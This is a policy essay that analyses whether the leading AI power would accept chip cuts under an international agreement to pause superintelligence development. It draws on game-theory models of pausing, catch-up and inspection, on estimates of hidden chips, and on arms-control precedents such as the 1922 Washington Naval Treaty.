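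MIRI's other objection is that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but neither side stopped. A delay is a small punishment for a state that believes it is competing for world dominance. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a state that halts its programme loses as much as it would if it carried on and was attacked, since either way it loses only the programme.

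Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections suggest a recursion would take months or years, and that vague warnings can deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that threshold lies. They add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would slow it down. Their best reply is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence unstable, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

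The threat of sabotage makes a lead worth less than a simple comparison of chips would suggest. If the threat works, the leader cannot use its advantage to dominate. If it fails, the leader may have to develop AI under repeated attack, and its projects are the most likely targets because they would be the first to reach the point that triggers sabotage.

Outright war seems much less likely than sabotage, at least for now. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, and note that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, so the danger of war would be greatest just as the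 leader was about to win.

The leader could reduce this danger without giving up chips. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States may only need to convince rivals that it would not trample them if it became dominant, though the paper does not claim this is the best option. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, agree that an all-out race endangers the United States, but propose making the country more resilient instead of disrupting its technological progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes both resilience and mutual restraint.

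The leader gives up less under these measures than under deep cuts, but promises of good behaviour are hard for a rival to check. MIRI would instead limit something easier to monitor, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A cap on the leader's chips would be one such limit. It would also lengthen the leader's breakout time, which would give the rival less reason to strike early.

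In "Story 2", a scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an American company working with the government in early 2026 builds an AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other state steals the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to build a superintelligence and threatens war if they continue. To avoid a war that could turn nuclear, the two governments sign a mostly one-directional agreement, under which China checks that American development is moving slowly. The United States does little checking in return because China has few chips to monitor. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

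In this story the leader keeps its chips but gives up speed and some secrecy. Scher and Thiergart offer it as a plausible future, not their main prediction, and they do not explain why Washington would believe the threat. Washington would also learn little about Chinese chips, and that knowledge is what makes inspection valuable to it.

### A disaster that both sides would suffer

If the leader lost control of a superintelligence, it would suffer along with everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing are therefore self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a race makes both war and loss of control more likely. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop if the other stopped, and races only because it doubts that the other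 will.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the race more pessimistically, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will stop. The technology's accumulated risks may explain the difference between the two views. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, added risks such as misuse and misalignment to another RAND model and found that they could create conditions for cooperation.

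A shared danger does not stop a race by itself, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives. A first strike is worthwhile there only if the prize exceeds

$$\frac{I + (1 - \pi)D}{\pi}$$

where $I$ is the cost of the attack, $D$ the destruction that retaliation would cause, and $\pi$ the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. The more terrible the war, the larger the prize has to be.

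A state that waits in an AI race has no such safety. If the leader's AI works, the leader dominates the follower, and if the leader loses control, the follower suffers the full disaster anyway. Fear of the disaster therefore gives the follower good reason to hold back only if the leader does too.

In November 2025, MIRI drafted a treaty on this basis, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for runs above $10^{22}$. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods and ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. States would keep their chips and go on using existing models, perhaps for decades, until researchers had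 learned to build superintelligence safely.

The leader loses more than its rivals under the same rules because it has more to lose. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also expect it to delay useful inventions, expose some secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse. They write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, while governments take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely, such as nuclear accidents. A lead would not protect the United States from this risk, since an American system that escaped control would threaten Americans too.

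Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They use this figure to argue for a treaty instead of a unilateral pause.

The weakest part of the case is the probability it assigns to the risk. Several AI companies hope to use AI systems to solve the alignment problem, or how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Scher and colleagues call this plan an irresponsible gamble. A government that expected the plan to succeed would put the risk well below 10% and might reasonably keep its lead.

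### Where the leader's choice flips

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. Pausing here means continuing to develop AI with complete safety, so a state that pauses can still win. Racing makes a state faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI.

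A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth $-C$ to both sides. If the winner takes everything, $W$ is 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. A $C$ of 5 then puts catastrophe five times as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it.

The frontrunner pauses alongside a rival that pauses if

$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-B}\right)P_L - 1$$

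and pauses even though its rival is racing if

$$C \geq \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B} - 1\right)P_L - 1$$

Here $s$ is the probability that a hastily built AI stays under control, $P_L$ is the frontrunner's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and $B$ measures how much racing improves a state's odds. (The $e$ in these formulas is the mathematical constant, not enmity.)

Roussel and colleagues assume that taking greater risks increases speed, and $B$ is 1.5 in their main case. The table below holds $B$ at 1.5 and varies only the risk, to represent governments that disagree about how dangerous the same haste is. The leader has a 70% chance of winning an equal race, and the winner takes everything. The last column, which goes beyond their model, gives the cost at which the leader would rather sign a treaty that left both sides an even chance of a safe win than continue a race in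 which neither pauses.

| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Leader pauses if the rival pauses | Leader pauses even if the rival races | Leader trades its lead for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | at any cost | 1.4 | at any cost |
| 15% | 0.6 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 3.7 | 19 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 22 | 102 | 19 |

Suppose the leader considers a catastrophe five times as bad as winning is good, so $C = 5$. If it believes the risk of catastrophe is 15%, it pauses whatever its rival does. At 5% it pauses only if its rival does, and at 1% it races even if its rival pauses. If the leader then decides that winning is worth twice as much, $C$ falls to 2.5. At a 5% risk, it now races even if its rival pauses, and it rejects the treaty it would have signed before.

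These differences are well within the range of expert opinion. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. They chose 15% to cover other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control. In the 2023 survey that MIRI cites, 38% of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Whether a leader signs could therefore depend on which respectable estimate they accept.

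The choice of $C$ matters at least as much. Someone who takes extinction seriously would probably put it far above 5. If $C$ is above about 100, even a 1% risk is enough to make the leader stop alone, which is close to MIRI's position. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite extreme, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear it could return in an AI race. A government that considers catastrophe no worse than defeat has a $C$ of 0, and would race at a 15% risk even if its rival had stopped.

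The current American government seems closer to racing. Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues find little sign that his administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned. But the prize may be smaller than he thinks. According to RAND, a nation that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it better withstands the disruption AI causes. If the winner's advantage is half as large, the leader in the table's 15% row pauses alongside its rival whatever the cost.

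Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. If they are right, the leader faces the lower thresholds for a rival that pauses. However, the model overstates the case for a pause in one respect, because in it someone still wins safely, whereas MIRI's treaty might leave everyone without superintelligence for decades. The table's last column would apply to such a treaty only if the leader considered that outcome about halfway between victory and defeat.

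The rival is harder to persuade than the leader, because the rival has its best chance to overtake when the leader has paused. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, a leader with a 70% chance of winning pauses alongside its rival if the harm from catastrophe is at least 0.6, but the rival joins in only if the harm is at least 2.6. If the two were level, the threshold would be 1.6 for both. Deeper cuts by the leader would therefore make the rival more willing to pause, but they would also make the leader more tempted to cheat. Two equal states can also easily get stuck in a race that neither wants. If the harm is between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it knew that the other had, but race if it thought that the other was racing.

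## Would deeper cuts leave the leader exposed?

A leader that accepts limits must be able to respond if its rival breaks them. Suppose both sides have stopped building more capable AI and the rival secretly starts again. The leader keeps its lead if it discovers the violation and resumes its own work before the rival draws level. The time it has to do this depends on how fast the rival could catch up while the leader stood still. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, calculates this time and how it shrinks during a pause. Gan does not study treaties that cut the leader's chips, but the paper's equations can be used to estimate the effect of such a cut.

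### How long a paused leader stays ahead

The rival in the model advances in two ways. Its own research adds $a$ units of capability a month, and diffusion closes a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is $G_0$, the rival draws level after

$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \quad \text{where} \quad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

is the ratio of diffusion to the rival's own research at the moment of the halt.

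In the main scenario, both sides pause when AI can automate the engineering work of AI development. The rival is six months behind. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the rival's initial progress, so $u$ is about 4.4 and the formula gives a catch-up time of about 16 months. The full model gives 12 months because the rival's chip stock grows and its AI gets better at research in the meantime. Both figures are well above six months because, as the rival gets closer, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

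Gan chose these inputs to match judgments in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Epoch AI provides some evidence for the lead, finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The one-year catch-up estimate is much less certain because no leader has ever halted.

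The capability gap stays the same during a pause that both sides respect, but each side's chip stock keeps growing. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.74 after two. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a violation would therefore catch it in time at the start, but not a year later.

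In this scenario, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month mutual pause spent on safety research lowers that to 27%, and if only the leader pauses for 12 months, the risk is 29%. But a mutual pause can continue after month 12, when a leader pausing alone would lose its lead, and extending it to 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

These percentages depend on the generous assumption that the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI also ends the danger from the other country's programme. Without that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79% risk. The underlying 75% figure for the leader's own unpaced development comes from AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example".

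### What it takes to deter cheating

Gan then asks whether both countries would comply. Each can pause or secretly advance, and the payoffs are the same for both:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

These numbers assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one pulls ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth $0.9 \times (1 + 2) - 0.2 = 2.5$ to each country.

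Inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of $m$ findings a month. If the other side has a window of $w$ months in which to respond, the cheater escapes discovery with probability $e^{-mw}$ and receives 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other side restarts and both end up racing, for 1.0 each. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$e^{-mw}(3.2 - 1.0) \leq 2.5 - 1.0, \quad \text{so} \quad m \geq \frac{0.383}{w}$$

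Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff by $27m$, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so $m$ can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least $0.383/0.0556 = 6.89$ months, the critical window. The rival's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperating adds.

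The date changes a lot with the inputs. It falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. A rival that copied nothing and kept pace through its own research would catch up in six months, so the window would also be too short from the first day.

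An agreement that passes this test could still leave the leader badly exposed. At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that deters a cheater would have only a 32% chance of catching one in time. It deters because a cheater loses so much when caught. Even the most monitoring that the two countries in the model would pay for would miss about half of all breakouts. A government that couldn't tolerate a 50% chance of being overtaken would want far more inspection than that.

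The payoffs are also assumptions, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. When the game uses the scenario's own risk of catastrophe, a race is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a violation. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. At that level of risk, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Month 18.9 is useful for comparing treaties, but it is not a forecast of how long one would last.

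### Parity from above and parity from below

A rival with the leader's research capacity could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. This problem arises only if the rival's chip stock rises, so it isn't an objection to every treaty that brings the two countries' stocks closer together.

The catch-up formula does not include the leader's own chips. While the leader is paused, the rival has the same distance to cover whether the leader owns 10 million chips or 1 million. The leader could therefore cut its stock to the rival's level and have as much warning as before. Letting the rival build up to the leader's level would be far more dangerous, even though either treaty would leave both sides with the same number of chips.

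The leader should worry about the rival's absolute level of research compute. A rival that is six months behind and copies nothing would catch up within the critical window if its research compute exceeded about 36% of the leader's original amount. At the present ratio of about seven to one in the leader's favor, and with chips used equally well, the rival would need 9.9 months.

Cutting the rival's chip stock lengthens the window slightly. Slowing the rival's own research by 25% adds 1.5 months, but it would require cutting the rival's research chips by 44%, because research speed in the model rises only with the square root of compute. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, so better security at American companies could help the leader more than a large Chinese cut.

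### How far the leader could cut

What the leader loses by cutting is speed after a restart. To avoid being overtaken, it must at least match the pace of the rival's own research, which in the main scenario is 0.131 of the leader's full speed when both have equally capable AI. If the leader keeps a fraction $k$ of its research compute, its speed falls to $k^{1/2}$ of what it was. It stays ahead if

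$$k^{1/2} \geq 0.131, \quad \text{so} \quad k \geq 0.131^2 \approx 0.017$$

In principle, the leader could give up about 98% of its research compute without falling behind, provided both stocks grew at the same rate afterwards. But it would have no margin left. The table below applies the constant-speed version of the model to a leader that restarts at the start of the pause while the rival races.

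| Research compute the leader keeps | Its research speed | What happens to its lead in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Grows by about three-quarters |
| 38% | 62% | Stays the same |
| 14% | 37% | Shrinks to about half |
| 1.7% | 13% | Shrinks almost to nothing |

The 14% row corresponds to parity between the chips now located in the United States and in China. The leader would lose half its lead but stay ahead.

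The 1.7% figure is too low to use as a target because it depends on the guess that China would need a year to catch up. To fit that guess, the model treats China's own research as no more productive than research using 1.7% of US compute, although China has about 14% as much compute as the United States. If Chinese developers used their chips as well as American developers do, the United States would have to keep 14% of its compute, the same amount China has.

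The leader would also have to keep more if research depended more heavily on compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes AI research about five times as fast. On that estimate, the 1.7% rises to 5.5%. A cut to parity therefore seems survivable, but a cut below parity relies on the rival's researchers getting much less out of each chip.

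The leader might finish first even if a rival overtook it during the pause. If the rival cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waited until the end, the rival would pass the frozen frontier at month 12 but then slow down, because it would have nobody left to copy. Gan calculates that the leader would be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The rival would need until about month 48, so the leader could cut its research compute by up to about 95% and still finish first. But finishing first would do little to protect the leader if the rival could cause lasting harm during the two years it was ahead, for instance through cyberattacks.

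Very deep cuts are also a poor idea if the rival has not stopped. In the scenario's full-speed race, the leader puts half its compute into making AI more capable. If it alone lowers that share to 5% and spends 25% on safety, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80% to 41%. If it cuts the share to 0.85%, the lowest that keeps it ahead, the risk is back up to 67%, and nearly all of that comes from the rival's AI.

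### Being able to restart

All these estimates assume that the leader can respond with the chips it has kept. If it had to rebuild first, it would probably be too late. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt centre would take 12. In Gan's game, a four-month delay would make the agreement unsupportable after about month four, and a 12-month delay would rule it out.

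The method of enforcement can also delay a restart. Some proposals would build the treaty's rules into the chips, so that the hardware would not run prohibited work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state that had secretly learned to disable these locks could start such work at once, while the honest side would still have to learn how to unlock its own chips. Chips that only report what they are doing avoid this problem, because the honest side can return to full speed as soon as it discovers the violation. Locks may still be the better choice if even a brief violation could be decisive, since a response would then come too late.

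The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prevent this kind of response. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and remove its large chip clusters during that time, because one state's departure could restart the race. This fits their view that racing is the worst outcome, but a leader could not answer a violation by withdrawing and racing, and would have to trust the other parties to stop the violator.

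The leader must also be willing to restart. With Gan's payoffs, restarting is better than waiting only if the leader expects to win more than a third of the control at stake. A leader that had cut far below its rival might expect to win less than that and stay paused. The rival could then cheat openly, and inspection would no longer deter it.

### Why the leader's chips worry the rival

The rival also faces the risk that the other side will cheat, and it has less time to react. In the earlier breakout example, it would have only 29 days to discover a forbidden training run and respond to an opponent that was already ahead.

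Gan does not derive how long the rival would have if the leader broke out. The main version fixes this window at 12 months, because the catch-up formula doesn't apply to a leader that is already in front. An alternative version lets the window shrink as the leader's compute grows. In it, a secret American programme becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in the first 12 months after the pause began. By month 24 the leader could make that much progress in 3.9 months. In this version the leader's chips end the agreement, at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

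Deeper cuts by the leader would help in that case. Compute doubles every six months, so halving a country's stock delays by six months the date when its breakout becomes too fast to deter. The agreement lasts until the first of the two countries reaches that date. The figures in the table depend on each country keeping the stated share of the compute it would otherwise have and being unable to recover the rest quickly.

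| Leader keeps | Rival keeps | Leader's breakout too fast after month | Rival's breakout too fast after month | Agreement lasts until month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 12.4 | 18.9 | 12.4 |
| Half | All | 18.4 | 18.9 | 18.4 |
| Half | Half | 18.4 | 24.9 | 18.4 |
| A quarter | Half | 24.4 | 24.9 | 24.4 |

If the leader has already halved its stock, a matching cut by the rival doesn't make the agreement last longer, because the leader's breakout is still the faster threat. A cut of 75% by the leader and 50% by the rival makes the agreement last about twice as long as it would with no cuts. This is the model's best argument for asking more of the leader, but it depends on the assumption about when an American breakout becomes decisive. If a decisive breakout took 18 months' worth of full-speed progress instead of 12, the leader's date with no cuts would be month 22.8. The rival's date,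 month 18.9, would come first, so the rival should make the first cut.

A large advantage for the leader also makes cheating more attractive to the rival, because the rival gains less from cooperating. In Gan's model, the agreement would last only until month 2.9 if the leader expected to win 60% of the control in an open race instead of half. At 45%, it would last until month 25.7. The model does not connect these shares to chips, but if a smaller stock of chips moved the leader from 60% towards 50%, both countries could benefit from a longer agreement. The leader would accept worse odds in a race to improve its chance of avoiding one.

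### Freezing growth

Capping the growth of both states' compute stocks would do more than a single cut, because the rival's catch-up time shrinks as its stock grows. If the rival's compute stops growing when the pause begins, its catch-up time stays at about 15 months for as long as the pause lasts. If growth stops after a year, the catch-up time stays at about 10.4 months. The freeze must begin before about month 23, or the catch-up time will already be shorter than the critical 6.89 months. Freezing the leader's stock at the start of the pause would lengthen the time it needs for a decisive breakout from 12 months to about 17.

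Both sides have to freeze their chip stocks. If only the leader froze and the rival's stock kept doubling every six months, the rival's own research would match the leader's full speed in about 35 months, even from the very low starting point in Gan's scenario.

The main danger of letting compute keep growing is that AI could advance much faster if the deal collapses. Forethought criticises Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a long pause, because it would let compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI-driven progress that would have taken a year could then take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, or less than a day if it failed in 2040. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the problem and has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's compute if the agreement fails.

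If every new chip goes to a monitored site, growth has the advantage of making a hidden stock a smaller share of the total each year, whereas a freeze preserves its share. A freeze also doesn't stop people from finding more efficient methods, which would shorten the window even with a fixed number of chips. A freeze is still probably safer for a leader that doubts the treaty will last, because it limits how much either side can do in the first weeks after a collapse.

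### Hidden chips under low caps

During the pause, the rival could use a hidden stock of chips for a secret programme while inspectors watched the declared ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total compute. In Gan's model, a secret programme that used only a third of the rival's compute and could not add more would need about 19 months to catch up. It would need 12 months in the main scenario, where it can use the rival's whole growing stock. Inspectors would thus have more time as long as they controlled the declared chips and the factories.

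The other danger comes after the agreement fails and both sides race with all their chips. A cheater can then add its hidden chips to its declared ones, and the same number of hidden chips gives it a larger relative advantage when declared stocks are small. The table shows a cheater's advantage in chips over an honest party under the same ceiling.

| Ceiling for each side (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 hidden | 660,000 hidden |
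|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1.02 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 million | 1.1 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |

A careful state would probably spread its hidden chips over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, and could combine widely separated clusters for training. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. The sites might not show up in electricity records, because naval reactors could power them. Scher and Thiergart note that there are at least a hundred of these reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more, and that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about five megawatts.

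Even sites on the public grid would be hard to pick out, because smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts. Inspectors looking for small clusters would therefore have to check many more buildings.

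The leader can protect itself by keeping a ceiling that exceeds the rival's by at least as many chips as the rival might have hidden. Against a rival with 1 million declared chips and 660,000 hidden, a leader that started with 10 million would keep 1.66 million and cut 83% instead of 90%. The leader needs only a slightly smaller cut to get this protection, but the rival has the same reason to want a margin against hidden American chips, and they cannot both have the higher ceiling. Lower ceilings make the dispute worse, because the same margin becomes a larger share of what each side is allowed to keep. The only way to shrink both margins is to find hidden chips or rule them out, so the leader cannot safely cut to parity until the search for them has made progress.

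## When have leading powers given up more than their rivals?

No state has yet given up AI chips under a treaty, so evidence of how a leader might behave has to come from treaties on older weapons. Three of these required clearly larger cuts from one side than from the other. In 1922 the United States gave up more battleship tonnage than Britain or Japan. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and in 1990 the Soviet alliance accepted cuts in tanks, artillery and aircraft almost three times as large as NATO's. None of these treaties gave the party that cut the most a lower permanent ceiling than its main rival, so they are precedents for a leader that cuts to parity, or cuts deeply and stays ahead, but not for one that accepts second place.

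### Battleships that Congress might never have bought

After the First World War, three navies were racing to build capital ships, the heavily armoured battleships and battle cruisers they expected to decide wars at sea. Britain had the strongest fleet, but the United States was building the most. Congress had approved 16 capital ships in 1916. By the autumn of 1921 the shipyards had finished one, and the other 15 were between roughly 4% and 86% complete.

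On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap all 15, although his government had already spent more than $330 million on them. The proposal, printed with the opening speeches by Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, asked for these cuts:

| Country | New ships cancelled (tons when complete) | Older ships scrapped (tons) | Total (tons) |
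|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 618,000 | 228,000 | 846,000 |
| Britain | 172,000 | 411,000 | 583,000 |
| Japan | 289,000 | 160,000 | 449,000 |

The United States would bear 45% of the total cut, but nearly three-quarters of its share consisted of unfinished ships. Among older ships, Britain would lose the most, though it had already scrapped some of them. The plan would leave the United States with about 500,000 tons and Japan with about 300,000. If unfinished ships count at their full weight, the United States would give up almost twice as much tonnage as Japan but only a slightly larger share of its fleet, about 63% compared with about 60%.

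Hughes may have traded away a naval building programme that Congress was unlikely to fund fully anyway. In *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994), the historian Thomas Buckley argues that neither Congress nor the public would have supported an expensive naval race. Congress had voted overwhelmingly for a resolution by Senator William Borah that called for talks with Britain and Japan on reducing naval construction, and in the 1920s it did not even pay for all the ships that the treaty allowed.

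John Maurer, in the same volume, is less sure that the ships were worthless as a threat. President Warren Harding wanted the battle cruisers, and he expected Congress to support building them if Britain or Japan refused a generous offer. If those countries wanted a race, he told a journalist, "then the United States is going to go to it". Maurer also disagrees with Bruce Berkowitz, an arms control analyst, who argues that the treaty was irrelevant because no government would have paid for a battleship race. British ministers had reluctantly decided to compete if talks failed.

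Nobody knows how many of the 15 ships Congress would have funded. It would probably have paid for the three battleships nearest completion, which needed perhaps another 18 months. Two of those entered service because Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had rushed to finish, and the United States and Britain each claimed two new ships in return. Funding for the other 12 was more doubtful. Maurer estimates that another year of work would have taken seven of them past the halfway mark and made them politically harder to scrap. Hughes made his offer when the ships were far enough along to worry his rivals but not so far that Congress felt it had to finish them.

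### What the United States got for its ships

By giving up the most tonnage under the Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, the United States ended up level with Britain and much further ahead of Japan than if all three had kept building. According to Buckley, the ratio of American, British and Japanese capital ships in 1928 would have been about 10 to 11 to 9 if the three countries had completed their building programmes. The treaty set it at 10 to 10 to 6, better known as 5:5:3. The official text, FCDO (1924), gives the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

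Japan accepted a lower limit than the United States mainly because it could not afford an arms race. Its naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and consumed almost a third of national spending, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, while the economy shrank by more than 8% in 1921. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, concluded that Japan could not keep up with a richer country and would be safer if neither expanded its fleet. His planners had demanded 70% of American strength, but he settled for 60% on condition that the United States and Britain stop fortifying their island bases in the western Pacific.

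This condition reduced the value of the ratio. Without strong bases in Guam and the Philippines, the American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan, and Japan gained naval dominance in its own region. Hughes believed that Congress would refuse to pay for the bases in peacetime, so he agreed, for the second time, to give up something it was unlikely to fund.

The United States also wanted to end the 1902 alliance between Britain and Japan. Harding's government thought the alliance gave Japan cover for expansion in Asia, though it did not expect to fight both countries. A separate treaty between the United States, Britain, Japan and France replaced the alliance with a promise to consult. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who managed the ratification, insisted that the Senate approve that treaty before the naval one. Japan also agreed to withdraw its troops from Siberia and return Shantung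 province to Chinese political control.

The savings are harder to measure. Buckley notes that annual naval spending stayed around $350 million through the 1920s, and that no historian had calculated the net savings. The government avoided the cost of finishing and crewing the ships, but it had to build replacements in the late 1930s at slightly higher prices, after shipyards had closed and skilled workers had left. Some of the money went into naval aviation instead. Two of the unfinished battle cruisers became the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

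The United States was not in decline when it made this bargain. Its share of world exports rose from 12.4% in 1913 to 16% in 1929, while Britain's fell from 15.4% to 11.8%. Britain was the declining leader at Washington, and it gave up first place. Prime Minister David Lloyd George had said he would pawn his shirt before letting America dominate the seas. But the British economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, newspapers were demanding spending cuts, and he feared that a naval race with the United States would end like the earlier one with Germany.

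Historians still disagree about whether he was right. Corelli Barnett called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history" and thought Britain should have kept Japan as an ally. Maurer thinks the treaty prevented a cold war between Britain and the United States. If Maurer is right, Britain gained more by accepting parity than it would have by building 12 more capital ships to keep a lead that the United States could afford to overtake.

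### Cruisers, and Japan's exit

The treaty provided no inspectors. Governments only had to tell one another which ships they were replacing and when they started new ones. This was good enough for a while because battleships are enormous and take years to build, which makes them hard to hide. Most of the serious violations came in the 1930s. After 1945, sceptics in the debate over the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, cited the naval treaties as proof that such agreements needed firm enforcement.

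The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains that the treaty limited battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers but not the number of smaller warships. Competition moved to the smaller ships. Hughes had proposed ceilings on cruisers and destroyers in the same 5:5:3 ratio, and on submarines as well. France, offended by its small battleship quota, refused these ceilings, which spared Britain the embarrassment of objecting that it needed more cruisers. Britain and Japan soon began large cruiser programmes, and American politicians complained that this broke the spirit of the deal.

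A naval conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain wanted 50 to 70 cruisers and the United States thought that far too many. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London in 1930 to limit smaller warships, but Japan got more than the three-fifths of British and American tonnage it had accepted for battleships. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaties at the end of 1936. By then it had seized Manchuria, the Depression had radicalised its politics, and its leaders no longer wanted the cooperation with Britain and the United States that had made a smaller navy acceptable.

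The treaty was still useful. Maurer judges that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than a battleship race would have been, and the battleship limits held for well over a decade. The greater damage may have come from the United States' failure to build up to its own limits, and from the slowness of both the United States and Britain to rearm when Japan, Germany and Italy turned hostile. A leading state that has given up the most also needs a legislature willing to pay for rebuilding when the treaty starts to fail.

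### Missiles that threatened different countries

In the 1980s the Soviet Union had more weapons to give up than the United States. It had deployed a new intermediate-range missile, the SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads and could reach any target in western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to accept new American missiles in Europe while supporting talks to limit the Soviet ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

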